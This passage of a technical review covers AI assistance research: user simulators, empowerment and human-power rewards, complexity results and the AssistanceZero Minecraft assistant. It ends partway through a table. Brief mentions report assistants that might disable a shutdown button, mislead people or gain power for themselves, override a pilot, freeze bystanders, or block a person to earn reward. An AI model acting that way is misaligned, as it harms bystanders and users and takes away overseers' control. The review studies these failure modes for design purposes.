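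The simulator reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. It objected 16 per cent of the time when the assistant endorsed a correct claim and 58 per cent of the time when the assistant endorsed a wrong one. Real users objected 7 and 12 per cent of the time. The simulator often corrected the belief it was supposed to hold.

This difference changes what an assistant should infer from silence. Suppose an assistant has just endorsed a claim that has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, and the user doesn't object. That chance falls to 11 per cent if users react as the simulator does, but only to 19 per cent if they react as real users do. An assistant that learned from this simulator would therefore treat silence as evidence that the claim is right, although silence from real users is almost no evidence of that.

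Simulators based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 changed their behaviour between challenges and endorsements about as much as people did, but they objected far too often overall. Huang tried two remedies on the GPT simulator. Showing it real replies brought its overall rate of objections closer to the human rate, but didn't make it respond to disagreement. Telling it to use only what the user had shown they knew, and to react to whether the assistant agreed, restored most of the missing effect, although the simulator still disputed challenges it judged wrong. Language models labelled correctness and pushback, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern.

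### Building better simulators

Suh and colleagues found that fine-tuning the simulated user on real conversations improved the assistant more than refining the simulator's role-play. On a benchmark of real user requests, an assistant trained with the basic role-playing simulator beat the untrained one 55 per cent of the time. Starting the simulated conversations with real opening messages raised this to 60 per cent, giving the simulator a random personality raised it to 61, and fine-tuning the simulator on real conversations raised it to 68. Using a larger fine-tuned simulator raised it to 75 per cent, while using a larger role-playing simulator made no significant difference.

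Fine-tuning a simulator to behave like people is not always enough. The four specialised simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested had all been fine-tuned this way, but they scored below the best general-purpose models. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the specialised simulators could not follow the detailed instructions that a customer-service task requires. The open-ended writing that Suh and colleagues used for their human test requires less instruction-following.

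Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, trained simulators to judge the assistant as well as talk to it. Before each message, the simulator writes down what the user privately thinks of the last response and rates it from 1 to 5. This matters because users often rephrase a request without saying that the answer was bad. On 909 conversations with real user ratings, the smallest simulator's ratings correlated at 0.38 with the users' ratings, compared with 0.24 for a model of the same size that had only been told to play a user.

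The rating can also serve as the reward, which removes the need for a separate judge and cuts the computation needed for training by more than half. The best assistant trained this way met 41.4 per cent of the requirements on a benchmark, compared with 39.8 per cent for one trained with a role-player and a separate judge. Naous and colleagues did not test the assistants with people, and the private thoughts in the training data were another model's guesses.

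Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, rewarded a simulator when a judge could not tell its message from the real user's. Human judges who saw both messages picked the simulated one as real 57 per cent of the time in chat and 50 per cent of the time on Reddit. A rate above 50 per cent means that judges found the simulator more convincing than the real user, which can indicate that it has learned to please judges. Wang and colleagues capped the reward to discourage this. They did not train an assistant with the simulator, and a message can sound human even if the simulator objects at the wrong moments.

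Even a realistic simulator may not stay realistic during training. It learns how people responded to past assistants, while training produces an assistant that behaves differently. Suh and colleagues tested part of this problem with a second simulator, fine-tuned on later conversations with other models. The assistant trained with the original fine-tuned simulator still did best, scoring 82.8 against 76.8 for the best assistant trained with role-players. But if training leads an assistant to do something that no user in the data had seen, the simulator's prediction of how people would react is only a guess.

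## Can an assistant help without settling which goal is the right one?

When an assistant infers the wrong goal, its help can leave the person worse off than no help at all. A designer can avoid the inference by using a goal-agnostic reward, which is based on what the person could achieve under each possible goal. The person knows which goal is real and can act on it, so the assistant only has to improve their prospects.

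### Non-obstruction

The least demanding version of this idea is non-obstruction, which requires that switching the assistant on makes nobody worse off, whatever they want. The definition rests on a function from goals to human policies. For each goal $g$, it returns the policy that the person would follow if $g$ were their goal. Let $V_g(\pi_R)$ be the expected payoff for $g$ when the person follows that policy and the assistant follows $\pi_R$, and let $V_g(\text{off})$ be the payoff when the assistant is off. The assistant is non-obstructive for a set of goals $S$ if

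$$V_g(\pi_R) \ge V_g(\text{off}) \quad \text{for every } g \in S$$

Suppose the person with the old project folder could deal with it alone and would receive the payoffs in the first row.

| Assistant | Free space | Tidy up | Hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Archives the folder at once | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Lists duplicates, drafts a guide and leaves the rest to the person | 9 | 7 | 6 |

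With the earlier probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, archiving raises the expected value from 5.8 to 6.3. But it obstructs someone who wants space, because they would have done better alone. The assistant in the bottom row serves all three goals with a single policy and obstructs nobody, because the person uses its help differently in each case. Proponents argue that the main reason to want an AI that people can correct is the same, since correction keeps many goals within reach.

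Critics object that the definition depends mostly on the function from goals to policies. This function has to describe how well a person would pursue goals they may never have had, and the definition gives poor results whether the function overstates people's competence or describes it accurately. Suppose the assistant installs a powerful file tool that earns 10 points for any goal when used carefully but loses 20 when the user makes a mistake. If the function describes users who never make mistakes, the tool passes the test. But a user who makes a mistake one time in four averages 2.5 points, which is less than they would earn working alone, whatever their goal.

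An accurate function causes a different problem, because the assistant has to preserve the results of people's mistakes. Suppose two goals look alike for now, and the person is about to follow a plan worth 100 under the first and 40 under the second. The assistant knows of a plan worth 99 under the first and 90 under the second. Telling the person about it would lower the value under the first goal from 100 to 99, so non-obstruction forbids it. Allowing a small loss, such as 2 per cent, would solve this case, and both sides of the debate accepted that fix for the cases likely to arise.

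Proponents reply that they offered non-obstruction as a way of thinking about what makes an AI safe to switch on, not as a rule for choosing policies. They agree that nobody could compute the function. This answers the objection to the concept, but a designer who wants to build a reward from it still needs either a model of how people pursue each goal or a measure that doesn't require one.

### Empowerment as a reward

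Empowerment does without one. It measures how strongly a person's actions determine what happens, and its definition does not mention goals. Klyubin and colleagues proposed it in 2005 as the most information that a sequence of actions $A$ could carry about the state $S_T$ that follows $T$ steps later:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(A \mid s)} I(A; S_T \mid s)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits of information the actions give about the later state. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the person can bring about. Someone who can still delete, sort, package or archive the folder has 2 bits of empowerment, but has none if the assistant has already permanently deleted it.

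In *AvE* ("assistance via empowerment"), Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) added the person's empowerment, weighted by a constant, to the assistant's reward. They first tested this in a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The assistant could move the blocks but could not see the person's goal. They compared this assistant with assistants that inferred the goal from the person's movements. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal, and the average number of steps in the successful ones.

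| What the assistant used | Person in a corner | Person in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| The true goal | 100%, 4.10 steps | 100%, 1.91 steps |
| Inference over two goals, including the true one | 100%, 4.35 | 100%, 2.57 |
| Inference over two goals, without the true one | 92%, 4.51 | 55%, 3.30 |
| Inference over every space on the grid | 90%, 4.35 | 50%, 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100%, 5.24 | 100%, 4.80 |

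Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on the true goal. The person waited beside it, which gave the assistant no new evidence, and both stayed stuck. An empowering assistant would have moved the block, but it was slow. From the centre of the grid, the person needed nearly twice as many steps with it as with correct inference over two goals.

Computing empowerment takes too long for training with real people, so Du and colleagues replaced it with the variance of the positions reached in ten random simulations. They used this substitute to train a copilot program that shared the controls of a simulated lunar lander with 20 participants. Success rose from 17 per cent with an ordinary copilot to 33 per cent with the empowering one, which slowed and steadied the craft. Participants agreed that the empowering copilot made parts of the task easier, but their ratings of how much control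 they had did not differ significantly between the two. Both copilots also earned a reward for landing at the right site, although they couldn't see where it was, so the experiment was not entirely goal-agnostic. When the empowerment term was too large, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered without ever landing.

### Learning empowerment from behaviour

Random simulations say little about what a person can do in a complicated environment, where most random actions achieve nothing. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, instead measured how much a person's actual behaviour affects the future, which they called effective empowerment. Their reward compares two predictions of a later state $s^+$, one made with knowledge of the person's current action $a^H$ and one without it:

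$$r \approx \log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^R, a^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s, a^R)}$$

Suppose the person is equally likely to press either of two buttons. If each button leads to its own result, knowing which one they pressed doubles the probability of the result that follows, and the assistant earns 1 bit. If the assistant makes both buttons do the same thing, it earns nothing. The method estimates this probability ratio with neural networks that learn to distinguish later states that followed a given situation from states taken from elsewhere in the data. These networks produce successor representations. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant on the estimated reward.

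Myers and colleagues also proved a link between effective empowerment and the reward people receive. If $J$ is the person's average reward over all the goals they might have, and the assistant looks far enough ahead, then

$$J \ge \frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is now the total effective empowerment over time and $\beta$ is the person's rationality. The proof assumes a noisily rational person who can reach every state and whose possible rewards are spread evenly over all states. The last assumption is itself a belief about goals. The average says little about a person who cares about a few unusual outcomes. The result also sets only a minimum, so an assistant that increases empowerment does not necessarily increase the reward.

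In Du and colleagues' grid with two blocks, the new method eventually did as well as the old one. With more blocks, it did much better, and the old method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The researchers then tested the new method in *Overcooked*, a game in which two players prepare meals in an awkwardly laid-out kitchen. The simulated person had learned to play by imitating human players.

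| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

These scores favour effective empowerment, but the assistant that inferred rewards was a weak competitor. It did about as well as a random assistant in two kitchens and much worse in the third, so we can learn little from the comparison about goal inference that works. In one recorded game, the empowering assistant waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. It had learned to amplify the person's actions, which is not always the quickest way to serve a meal.

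### Language-model assistants

A programming assistant can write a long block of code that is correct except for one assumption about what the programmer wants. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained assistants to stop before making such an assumption. They argue that a person writing predictable text has little influence on what comes next, so the assistant should write that text and leave the unpredictable parts to the person.

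Their method cuts an existing program at a random point and asks a language model how likely the following text is. It finds the longest continuation $x$ for which

$$-\log_2 \hat\pi(x \mid \text{text so far}) < \eta$$

and trains the assistant to write exactly that much. At $\eta = 0.32$, the continuation as a whole must have a probability of at least 80 per cent. If the model gives the next four tokens (words or parts of words) probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90, their product is 0.83 and the assistant writes all four. If the fifth has a probability of 0.5, the product falls to 0.41 and the assistant stops. No one has to rate the suggestions or state a goal.

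In tests on 554 programming problems, the method raised a simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192 per cent over a fine-tuned baseline. Ellis and colleagues then asked 18 people to program with two assistants without telling them which was which. One used the new method with $\eta = 4$, and the other was the same model without the training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| | Empowering assistant | Untrained assistant |
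|---|---|---|
| Preferred for use in practice | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The study shows that people liked an assistant that interrupted less and stopped sooner. It is weaker evidence for empowerment itself, because the method never measures what the programmer can do after accepting a suggestion. Instead, it assumes that predictable text involves no important decision. That assumption is plausible for the competition problems in the tests, but a command that deletes a folder can be predictable and still deserve the user's attention. The assistants only completed text, so the results may not apply to agents that carry out whole tasks.

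### Measuring power by the goals a person can reach

Empowerment counts every difference a person can make, whether or not anybody could care about it. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, put goals back into the measure without asking which one is real. They argue that people's goals change, that behaviour doesn't identify them and that predictions of them will always be uncertain. Their assistant therefore forms no belief about anyone's actual goal. For each possible goal, it estimates the probability $V_h(s,g)$ that person $h$ would achieve it if they tried, and it combines these probabilities into a measure of power in bits:

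$$W_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g V_h(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

The exponent $\zeta$ is above 1, usually 2, so that reliable options count for more than doubtful ones. With $\zeta = 2$, a person who can achieve two goals for certain gets 1 bit, while a person with a 50 per cent chance of achieving each of four goals gets 0 bits.

Suppose that the person working alone has a 0.9 chance of freeing the space, a 0.5 chance of tidying the folder and a 0.4 chance of handing it over. The squares of these chances add up to 1.22, and the base-2 logarithm of that sum gives the person's power as 0.29 bits. An assistant that waits to be asked for any of the three might raise each chance to 0.95, which gives 1.44 bits. If it deletes the folder at once, the chance of freeing the space becomes 1 and the others become 0, so the person's power falls to zero. The assistant therefore ranks waiting above deleting without using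 the 50 per cent probability that the person wanted the space.

The measure also takes human error into account. A noisily rational person who chooses among $k$ options finds the right one with probability $e^\beta/(e^\beta + k - 1)$. Power is then greatest at

$$k \approx \frac{e^\beta - 1}{\zeta - 1}$$

With $\beta = 2$ and $\zeta = 2$, the best menu has about six options and gives the person 1.1 bits, while a menu of 20 gives only 0.65 bits. Maximising empowerment would favour the longest menu available, because empowerment is defined for a person who uses every option perfectly.

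To combine people, Heitzig and Potham use a formula that gives the most weight to those with the least power:

$$U(s) = -\Big(\sum_h 2^{-\xi W_h(s)}\Big)^{\eta}$$

The assistant maximises the expected discounted total of $U$ over time. The constants $\xi$ and $\eta$ set how strongly it avoids inequality between people and between moments. With $\xi = 1$, taking away someone's last choice between two goals they can reach with certainty raises their term in the sum from 0.5 to 1. Giving one other person unlimited power can lower that person's term by at most 0.5, so it can't make up for the loss. But giving two other people eight options each instead of two lowers the sum by 0.75, so the formula accepts the trade. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) gives a general result under which protecting one person's last choice against the gains of 100 others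 in the same position requires a $\xi$ of about 6.7.

The objective gives an assistant some reason to defer. The assistant will usually let people pause it, because they might want to. But it will usually disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help if they pressed it. This differs from the off-switch game, where the assistant defers because it can learn something from the person's decision. Heitzig and Potham also expect that the assistant may sometimes mislead people about one another's behaviour if that helps them coordinate, and may gain more power for itself than for people.

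In the only experiment in the 2025 paper, a robot shared a small grid with one simulated person behind a locked door. Any open square could be the person's goal. In each of five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without estimating which square the person wanted to reach.

This design needs the same function that was disputed in the debate over non-obstruction, because $V_h(s,g)$ depends on what the person would do if they had goal $g$. If the assistant's model of people exaggerates their abilities, it will give them options they can't use and count this as an increase in their power. Not inferring the goal avoids one source of error, but the assistant still depends on a model of the user.

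### Which goals count, and how much

Leaving goals out of the measure can be worse. Suppose the assistant can offer the person either three buttons, one for each folder goal, or a panel with 1,024 background colours. The buttons give 1.6 bits of empowerment and the colours give 10, so an assistant that maximises empowerment offers the colours. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) proved in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that an interface that serves people's goals can score arbitrarily lower on empowerment than one that controls only things irrelevant to any goal.

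They connected the two measures through goal revelation, the amount that an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens:

$$B(s) \le I(G;\xi \mid s) \le \mathcal{E}(s)$$

In this formula, $G$ is the goal, $\xi$ is the sequence of states that follows, and $B$ is a number that rises with the person's ability to achieve their goals. If people can reliably get what they want, an observer can infer their goals from the results, and their empowerment must be high. But goals can be easy to infer, and empowerment can be high, even when people can't get what they want. For example, if someone rewires the three buttons so that each produces the result meant for another, an observer can still work out what the person wanted, but the person never gets it. Even in simulated environments that ruled out both of these failures, the measures picked the same best state only about half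 the time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues concluded that only a measure of what people can achieve gives any guarantee.

A measure of achievement depends on how the designer divides up the goals. Suppose the assistant can keep the folder on the person's computer, where they can free space or tidy up but not hand it over, or move it to a shared drive, where they can only hand it over. With these three goals on the list, the person can achieve two if the folder stays and one if it moves. If the designer lists a handover to each of ten colleagues as a separate goal, the person can achieve ten if the folder moves, so the assistant moves it, even though nothing about the person has changed. An assistant with a belief about the goal would not switch for this reason, because the ten new goals would have to share the 20 per cent probability it gave to the single handover goal.

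Giving every listed goal equal weight is therefore still a choice of weights, and it can be a strange one. Heitzig and Potham recognise part of this problem. They advise against treating every state as a goal, partly because doing so causes problems when the model of the world becomes more detailed. They also warn that a convenient choice of goals could lead to wishful thinking.

### When the goal is plain

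Keeping options open does not serve someone well once they have made up their mind. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child. The child limits where the family can go on holiday, but nobody would want an assistant to discourage parenthood for that reason. Similarly, an assistant that maximises empowerment has a reason to ignore a clear request to delete the folder, because the deletion removes options. The human-power objective handles this better. It gives the assistant a reason to obey eventually, because the person could not achieve the goal of having the folder deleted if the assistant never obeyed. The assistant may ask for confirmation first.

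Du and colleagues suggested combining the two approaches, and Heitzig and Potham describe a simple way to do it, which is to weight each goal in the sum by the assistant's current belief:

$$\log_2 \sum_g b(g)\,V_h(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

In the folder example, standing ready gives a sum of $0.95^2 = 0.90$ whatever the assistant believes, while deleting the folder gives a sum equal to the probability that the person wants the space. The assistant therefore leaves the decision to the person until it is more than 90 per cent sure that they want the space, and then deletes the folder itself. This restores direct help when the goal is clear, but it also brings back the danger that the assistant is confident and wrong.

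### People other than the user

Giving one person more options can leave another with fewer. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this in small grids where an assistant moved boxes for a user while a bystander pursued their own goals. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the trained assistant left them with less influence over what happened than a randomly acting assistant did. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander was disempowered.

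| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Both designs often harmed bystanders, and goal inference caused more harm than empowerment when the assistant was most capable. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander. The empowerment calculation was based on random bystander movement, so the assistant had less to gain by stopping the bystander. Some of the harm was neglect, as when the assistant left a bystander trapped in the corner where they started because freeing them did nothing for the user.

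When the assistant was rewarded for the bystander's empowerment as well as the user's, the bystander's empowerment increased in 52 per cent of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, and did not change significantly in the rest. The joint reward also significantly reduced the user's reward, and it is not obvious how much weight each person should get. The human-power objective sets these weights through $\xi$, but Heitzig and Potham did not test them because their grid contained only one person.

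## How hard is it to compute a good policy, and what has been built?

An assistant with an accurate user model and a sensible reward still has to compute what to do. An exact plan specifies the assistant's response to every sequence of actions the person might take, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the task. Theorists have shown that an efficient general method is unlikely to exist, so developers have turned to special cases, approximations and neural networks.

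### Worst-case hardness

Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows polynomially with the problem's size $n$, as $n^2$ does, rather than exponentially, as $2^n$ does. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked efficiently. A PSPACE-complete problem is among the hardest in PSPACE, because an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in the class. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists.

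Fern and Tadepalli asked whether an assistant that doesn't know the goal can reach a given average reward in a given number of steps. They proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete even if all actions are deterministic. General POMDPs are equally hard, so the worst case is no easier when the only thing hidden is a goal that never changes.

The proof turns a two-player logic game into an assistance problem. The players take turns setting variables to true or false, and the second player wins if every clause on a list ends up true. Deciding whether the second player can always win is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. In the assistance version, the person sets the first player's variables by tossing a coin, and the assistant sets the rest. The person's hidden goal is one clause, drawn at random, and the assistant earns 1 if that clause is true at the end. The assistant learns nothing about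 the goal from the tosses, so it can average 1 only if it can make every clause true after every sequence of tosses, which is the same as always winning the game.

For example, suppose the person sets $x$, the assistant then sets $y$, and the clauses are "$x$ or $y$" and "not $x$ or not $y$". The assistant can always earn 1 by making $y$ the opposite of $x$. If the second clause is "$x$ or not $y$" instead, one clause fails whenever $x$ is false, so the assistant can average at most 0.75. With one toss there are two cases to check, but with 50 tosses there are more than a quadrillion. A predictable environment doesn't make the problem easier, because the person supplies all the randomness.

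Fern and Tadepalli called such problems pathological because the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late for the assistant to use the information. They looked for easier classes among tasks where the assistant only makes offers that the person can ignore without penalty.

| Type of problem | Difficulty of finding the best policy |
|---|---|
| Any kind of help, predictable environment | PSPACE-complete |
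| Offers only, unpredictable environment | PSPACE-complete |
| Offers only, predictable environment, a limited number of acceptable actions in each situation | NP-complete |
| Offers only, predictable environment, one acceptable action in each situation | Efficient |

The bottom two rows are about minimising the worst-case number of rejected offers. In the easiest case, the algorithm builds a tree of the paths to all the goals and gives each point a rank. An end point has rank 0. Any other point takes the rank of its highest-ranked branch, plus 1 if two branches tie for highest. The starting point's rank is the worst-case number of rejections for the best assistant. If eight folders lie at the ends of three successive two-way choices, that rank is 3. If they branch off one at a time from a single long path, it is 1, because the assistant can keep offering the next step along the path until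 the person leaves it.

These results concern the best possible policy, but a good policy can take much less computation to find. For example, the simple rule for making offers is quick to run, and the entropy of the goals limits its average number of rejections even in the second row of the table.

### Learning to help over many rounds

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues studied a person and an assistant who repeatedly play a short game. In each round, the person sees a goal and takes an action, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive the same reward between 0 and 1. The goal can change from round to round. They start with no common language, so they must learn what each action will mean.

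Assistance regret measures how well they do this over $T$ rounds:

$$\alpha \max_{\pi_H,\pi_R} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H,\pi_R;g_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward they received in round $t$. The first sum is what the best fixed pair of rules would have earned, where $\pi_H$ chooses the person's action for each goal and $\pi_R$ chooses the assistant's response to each action. The constant $\alpha$ sets the share of that total that counts as success. This differs from the regret used so far because the assistant in the benchmark doesn't know the goal either. If the person has two buttons and three goals, two of the goals must share a button even under the best rules.

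There are too many pairs of rules to try them all. With ten goals, five actions for the person and eight for the assistant, there are $5^{10} \times 8^5$ pairs, or about 320 billion. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues simplified the search by noting that once the assistant's rule is fixed, the person only has to choose the most useful action for each goal. The assistant's rule then works like a menu of actions and responses. Each new item adds less than it would to a shorter menu, because it helps only with goals that the other items serve badly. This property, called submodularity, makes good approximations possible.

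Suppose the person has two buttons that do nothing except send a signal, and there are six equally common goals for the old project folder. Operation A satisfies goals 1 to 3, operation B satisfies goals 4 to 6, and operation C satisfies goals 2 to 5. A greedy method assigns C to the first button because it covers the most goals. Adding A or B then covers only one more goal, for a total of five, while A and B together cover all six. With $k$ buttons, some operation always closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap to the best total, so each greedy choice does too. After $k$ choices, the gap is at most $(1-1/k)^k$ of the best total, which is less than $1/e$, so the greedy method always reaches at least $1 - 1/e$ of that total, or about 63 per cent.

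The algorithms in the paper are more elaborate, but they approach the same share in general repeated games. The person's algorithm plans a pair of rules from past goals and changes the plan as rarely as possible. The assistant's algorithm learns separately which response gives the highest reward after each action, and adapts when the plan changes. With $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, the total regret over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Halving the bound on that average takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree on a code before they start, the total regret grows only as $T^{1/2}$, and halving the bound takes about four times as many rounds.

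No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP. RP is the class of problems that an efficient randomised algorithm can solve with no false positives and only occasional false negatives, and few researchers expect it to contain all of NP. The proof builds on the button example, where choosing $k$ operations that satisfy as many goals as possible is the maximum coverage problem. Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than $1 - 1/e$ of the best coverage is NP-hard. A learner that guaranteed a larger share could solve hard coverage problems by playing the game on randomly drawn goals.

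The 63 per cent guarantee is for the worst case, and a pair may do much better in an ordinary game. It holds only if the person also follows the algorithm, the assistant sees the reward after every round, and the sequence of goals is fixed in advance. If an opponent could choose each goal in response to earlier play, then in some games with two signals, any learners would lose at least one sixth of a point per round on average. The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the number of goals, which is of little use when the goals are as numerous as the possible designs for a house.

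### When the person acts to be understood

Two players can sometimes settle on a code by reasoning about each other, without any practice rounds. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* analyzes this in a block-building game where the person wants either a wide shape (both remaining blocks at the side) or a tall one (one at the side and one on top). Each correct block adds 1 to the reward, and each wrong block subtracts 1. In one example, the robot initially assigns a probability of 0.2 to the wide shape.

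The analysis builds up four models, each based on the one before:

1. A person who ignores the robot starts at the side if they want the wide shape. If they want the tall one, they are equally likely to start at the side or on top.
2. A literal robot assumes that it is watching this person. A block at the side raises its belief in the wide shape only to 0.33, so it tends to finish the tall shape.
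3. A pedagogic person expects a literal robot and chooses the first block with the robot's response in mind.
4. A pragmatic robot expects a pedagogic person and interprets the first block accordingly.

The literal robot in this calculation is slightly noisy, so it sometimes picks the worse option. With $\beta = 1$ for the robot, it puts its block at the side 34 per cent of the time after the person starts at the side. If the person starts on top, it puts its own block on top 12 per cent of the time. The pedagogic person can then expect these rewards:

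| First block | If the person wants the wide shape | If the person wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

A person who wants the wide shape should start at the side, and a person who wants the tall one should now start on top. If the person is fully rational, a pragmatic robot that sees a block placed at the side assigns probability 1 to the wide shape, whereas the literal robot assigned it 0.33 after the same block.

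The paper proves that this one round of reasoning produces an optimal pair of policies if different goals lead to different first moves and the person gives up nothing by signalling the goal. The computing time is then proportional to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions each player has. The earlier paperclip game fails the second condition because the person gave up 0.02 to make the goal clear.

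Pragmatic inference also depends on how consistently people signal. If the person's $\beta$ is 1, a block at the side raises the pragmatic robot's belief only from 0.20 to 0.31. The belief exceeds 0.50 only if $\beta$ is above about 2.7.

A greater danger is that the person isn't signalling at all. Suppose 20 per cent of people want the wide shape. A literal robot always builds the tall one, so it fails 20 per cent of the time. A pragmatic robot never fails with fully rational, pedagogic people. But with people who ignore the robot, it misreads half of those who want the tall shape and fails 40 per cent of the time. The paper replies that a pragmatic robot at least responds to what people do, so they can get either shape once they know how to ask for it. The experiments used only simulated players, so they don't show whether real people would work out how to ask.

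### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw and colleagues gave up guarantees and trained a neural network on a much larger problem. Their Minecraft game uses an 11 × 10 × 10 grid in which each location holds one of ten block types, including air. Players can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. This gives more than 20,000 possible actions, although most are unavailable at any moment. The hidden goal, one of more than $10^{400}$ possibilities, is a house from a collection that people built for an earlier study.

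The reward is the reduction in edit distance to the goal. If $d(s,g)$ is the smallest number of placements and breakages that would turn the current state into the house, an action that leads from $s$ to $s'$ earns

$$d(s,g) - d(s',g)$$

Placing a correct block earns 1 and breaking it loses 1, so an assistant can't accumulate reward by undoing and repeating its own work, as the vacuum robot could. The game also rewards help at different levels of certainty. An assistant can dig a foundation while knowing very little about the house, but it needs specific information to add the decorations.

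PPO easily learned to build houses that it could see, but when the house was hidden, it learned to do almost nothing because of the noisy reward described earlier. It had to learn to predict the house and to act on the prediction at the same time. If a block has a 60 per cent chance of belonging in a certain place, placing it earns 0.2 on average. But each attempt earns either 1 or −1, so it takes about a hundred attempts to tell that average apart from zero.

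Rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself helped slightly. Laidlaw and colleagues warned that this change could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the person from placing blocks so that it could place them itself.

AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go with tree search, which means simulating many sequences of moves and concentrating on the promising ones. Tree search has to know where each move leads and what it earns. In chess the rules provide this, but in the building game the next state depends on the person and the reward depends on the hidden house. The network therefore has four outputs:

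- a probability for each action the assistant could take
- an estimate of the total future reward
- for every location, a probability for each type of block in the finished house
- a probability for each action the person might take next

At each step of a simulated sequence, the search picks a promising action for the assistant and samples an action for the person from the network's predictions. It then works out the resulting state and estimates the reward as

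$$\hat R(h,a^H,a^R) = \sum_g \hat p(g \mid h')\, R(s,a^H,a^R;g)$$

where $h'$ is the history after both actions and $\hat p$ is the network's belief about the house. This is the expected-value reward with a learned belief in place of an exact one. If the network gives a location a probability of 0.8 of being stone and 0.2 of being empty, placing stone there is worth 0.6. The search averages the results of many such sequences and favours the actions that did best. A separate prediction for each location spares the network from having to list whole houses.

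After each batch of games, training moves the action probabilities towards the search's choices and the value estimate towards the reward earned. It also corrects the other two predictions using the true house and the person's real moves. The assistant built nothing useful unless its network had memory of earlier steps. The house predictions tended to overfit to recent houses, and removing a penalty that discouraged this reduced the assistant's share of the building from 25 to 18 per cent.

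The table shows the results over 1,000 games with houses that were not in the training set. The simulated person had learned to imitate real players.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Basic PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best PPO variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

With AssistanceZero, the person and the assistant completed more of the house, and the person took 21 per cent fewer actions. Turning off the tree search after training made no difference, so the network had learned to act equally well without it.

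### Choosing a user model for the game

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight user models to find one that would produce a helpful assistant. Two learned to build houses for reward alone, and one of these approximated noisy rationality. Three imitated real players, using 18 recorded games by five people. In half of those games, an experienced player acted as the assistant. The last three, called piKL models, used tree search to look for rewarding actions but stayed close to what an imitation model would do. The table shows the main types. Prediction error is the cross-entropy on games that people played alone, and lower is better.

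| User model | Prediction error | House completed alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only (PPO, close to noisy rationality) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward only (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation, all recorded games | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning, all recorded games | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward-based models built much faster than people and predicted their actions poorly. The imitation models predicted people well, but accumulated small errors that slowed their building. Imitation with planning came close to real people on both measures. When the researchers tested each assistant with all eight user models, assistants trained with imitation and planning generally did best, and those trained with reward-based models did worst. This is evidence against using noisy rationality to model users in this game, although most of the theory assumes noisy rationality.

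Even the best model of the person plans as a solo builder would, assuming that the assistant will do nothing. It may copy signals that people gave in the recorded games, but it doesn't plan to teach the assistant anything.

### Comparison with imitation and tests with people

Laidlaw and colleagues also built an assistant with methods similar to those used for language models. They pretrained a network to predict a builder's next action, using 10,000 games by a simulated player with the house plans removed. They then fine-tuned it to imitate the experienced human assistant. This table uses the imitation-with-planning user model, which builds more on its own than the earlier simulated person.

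| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
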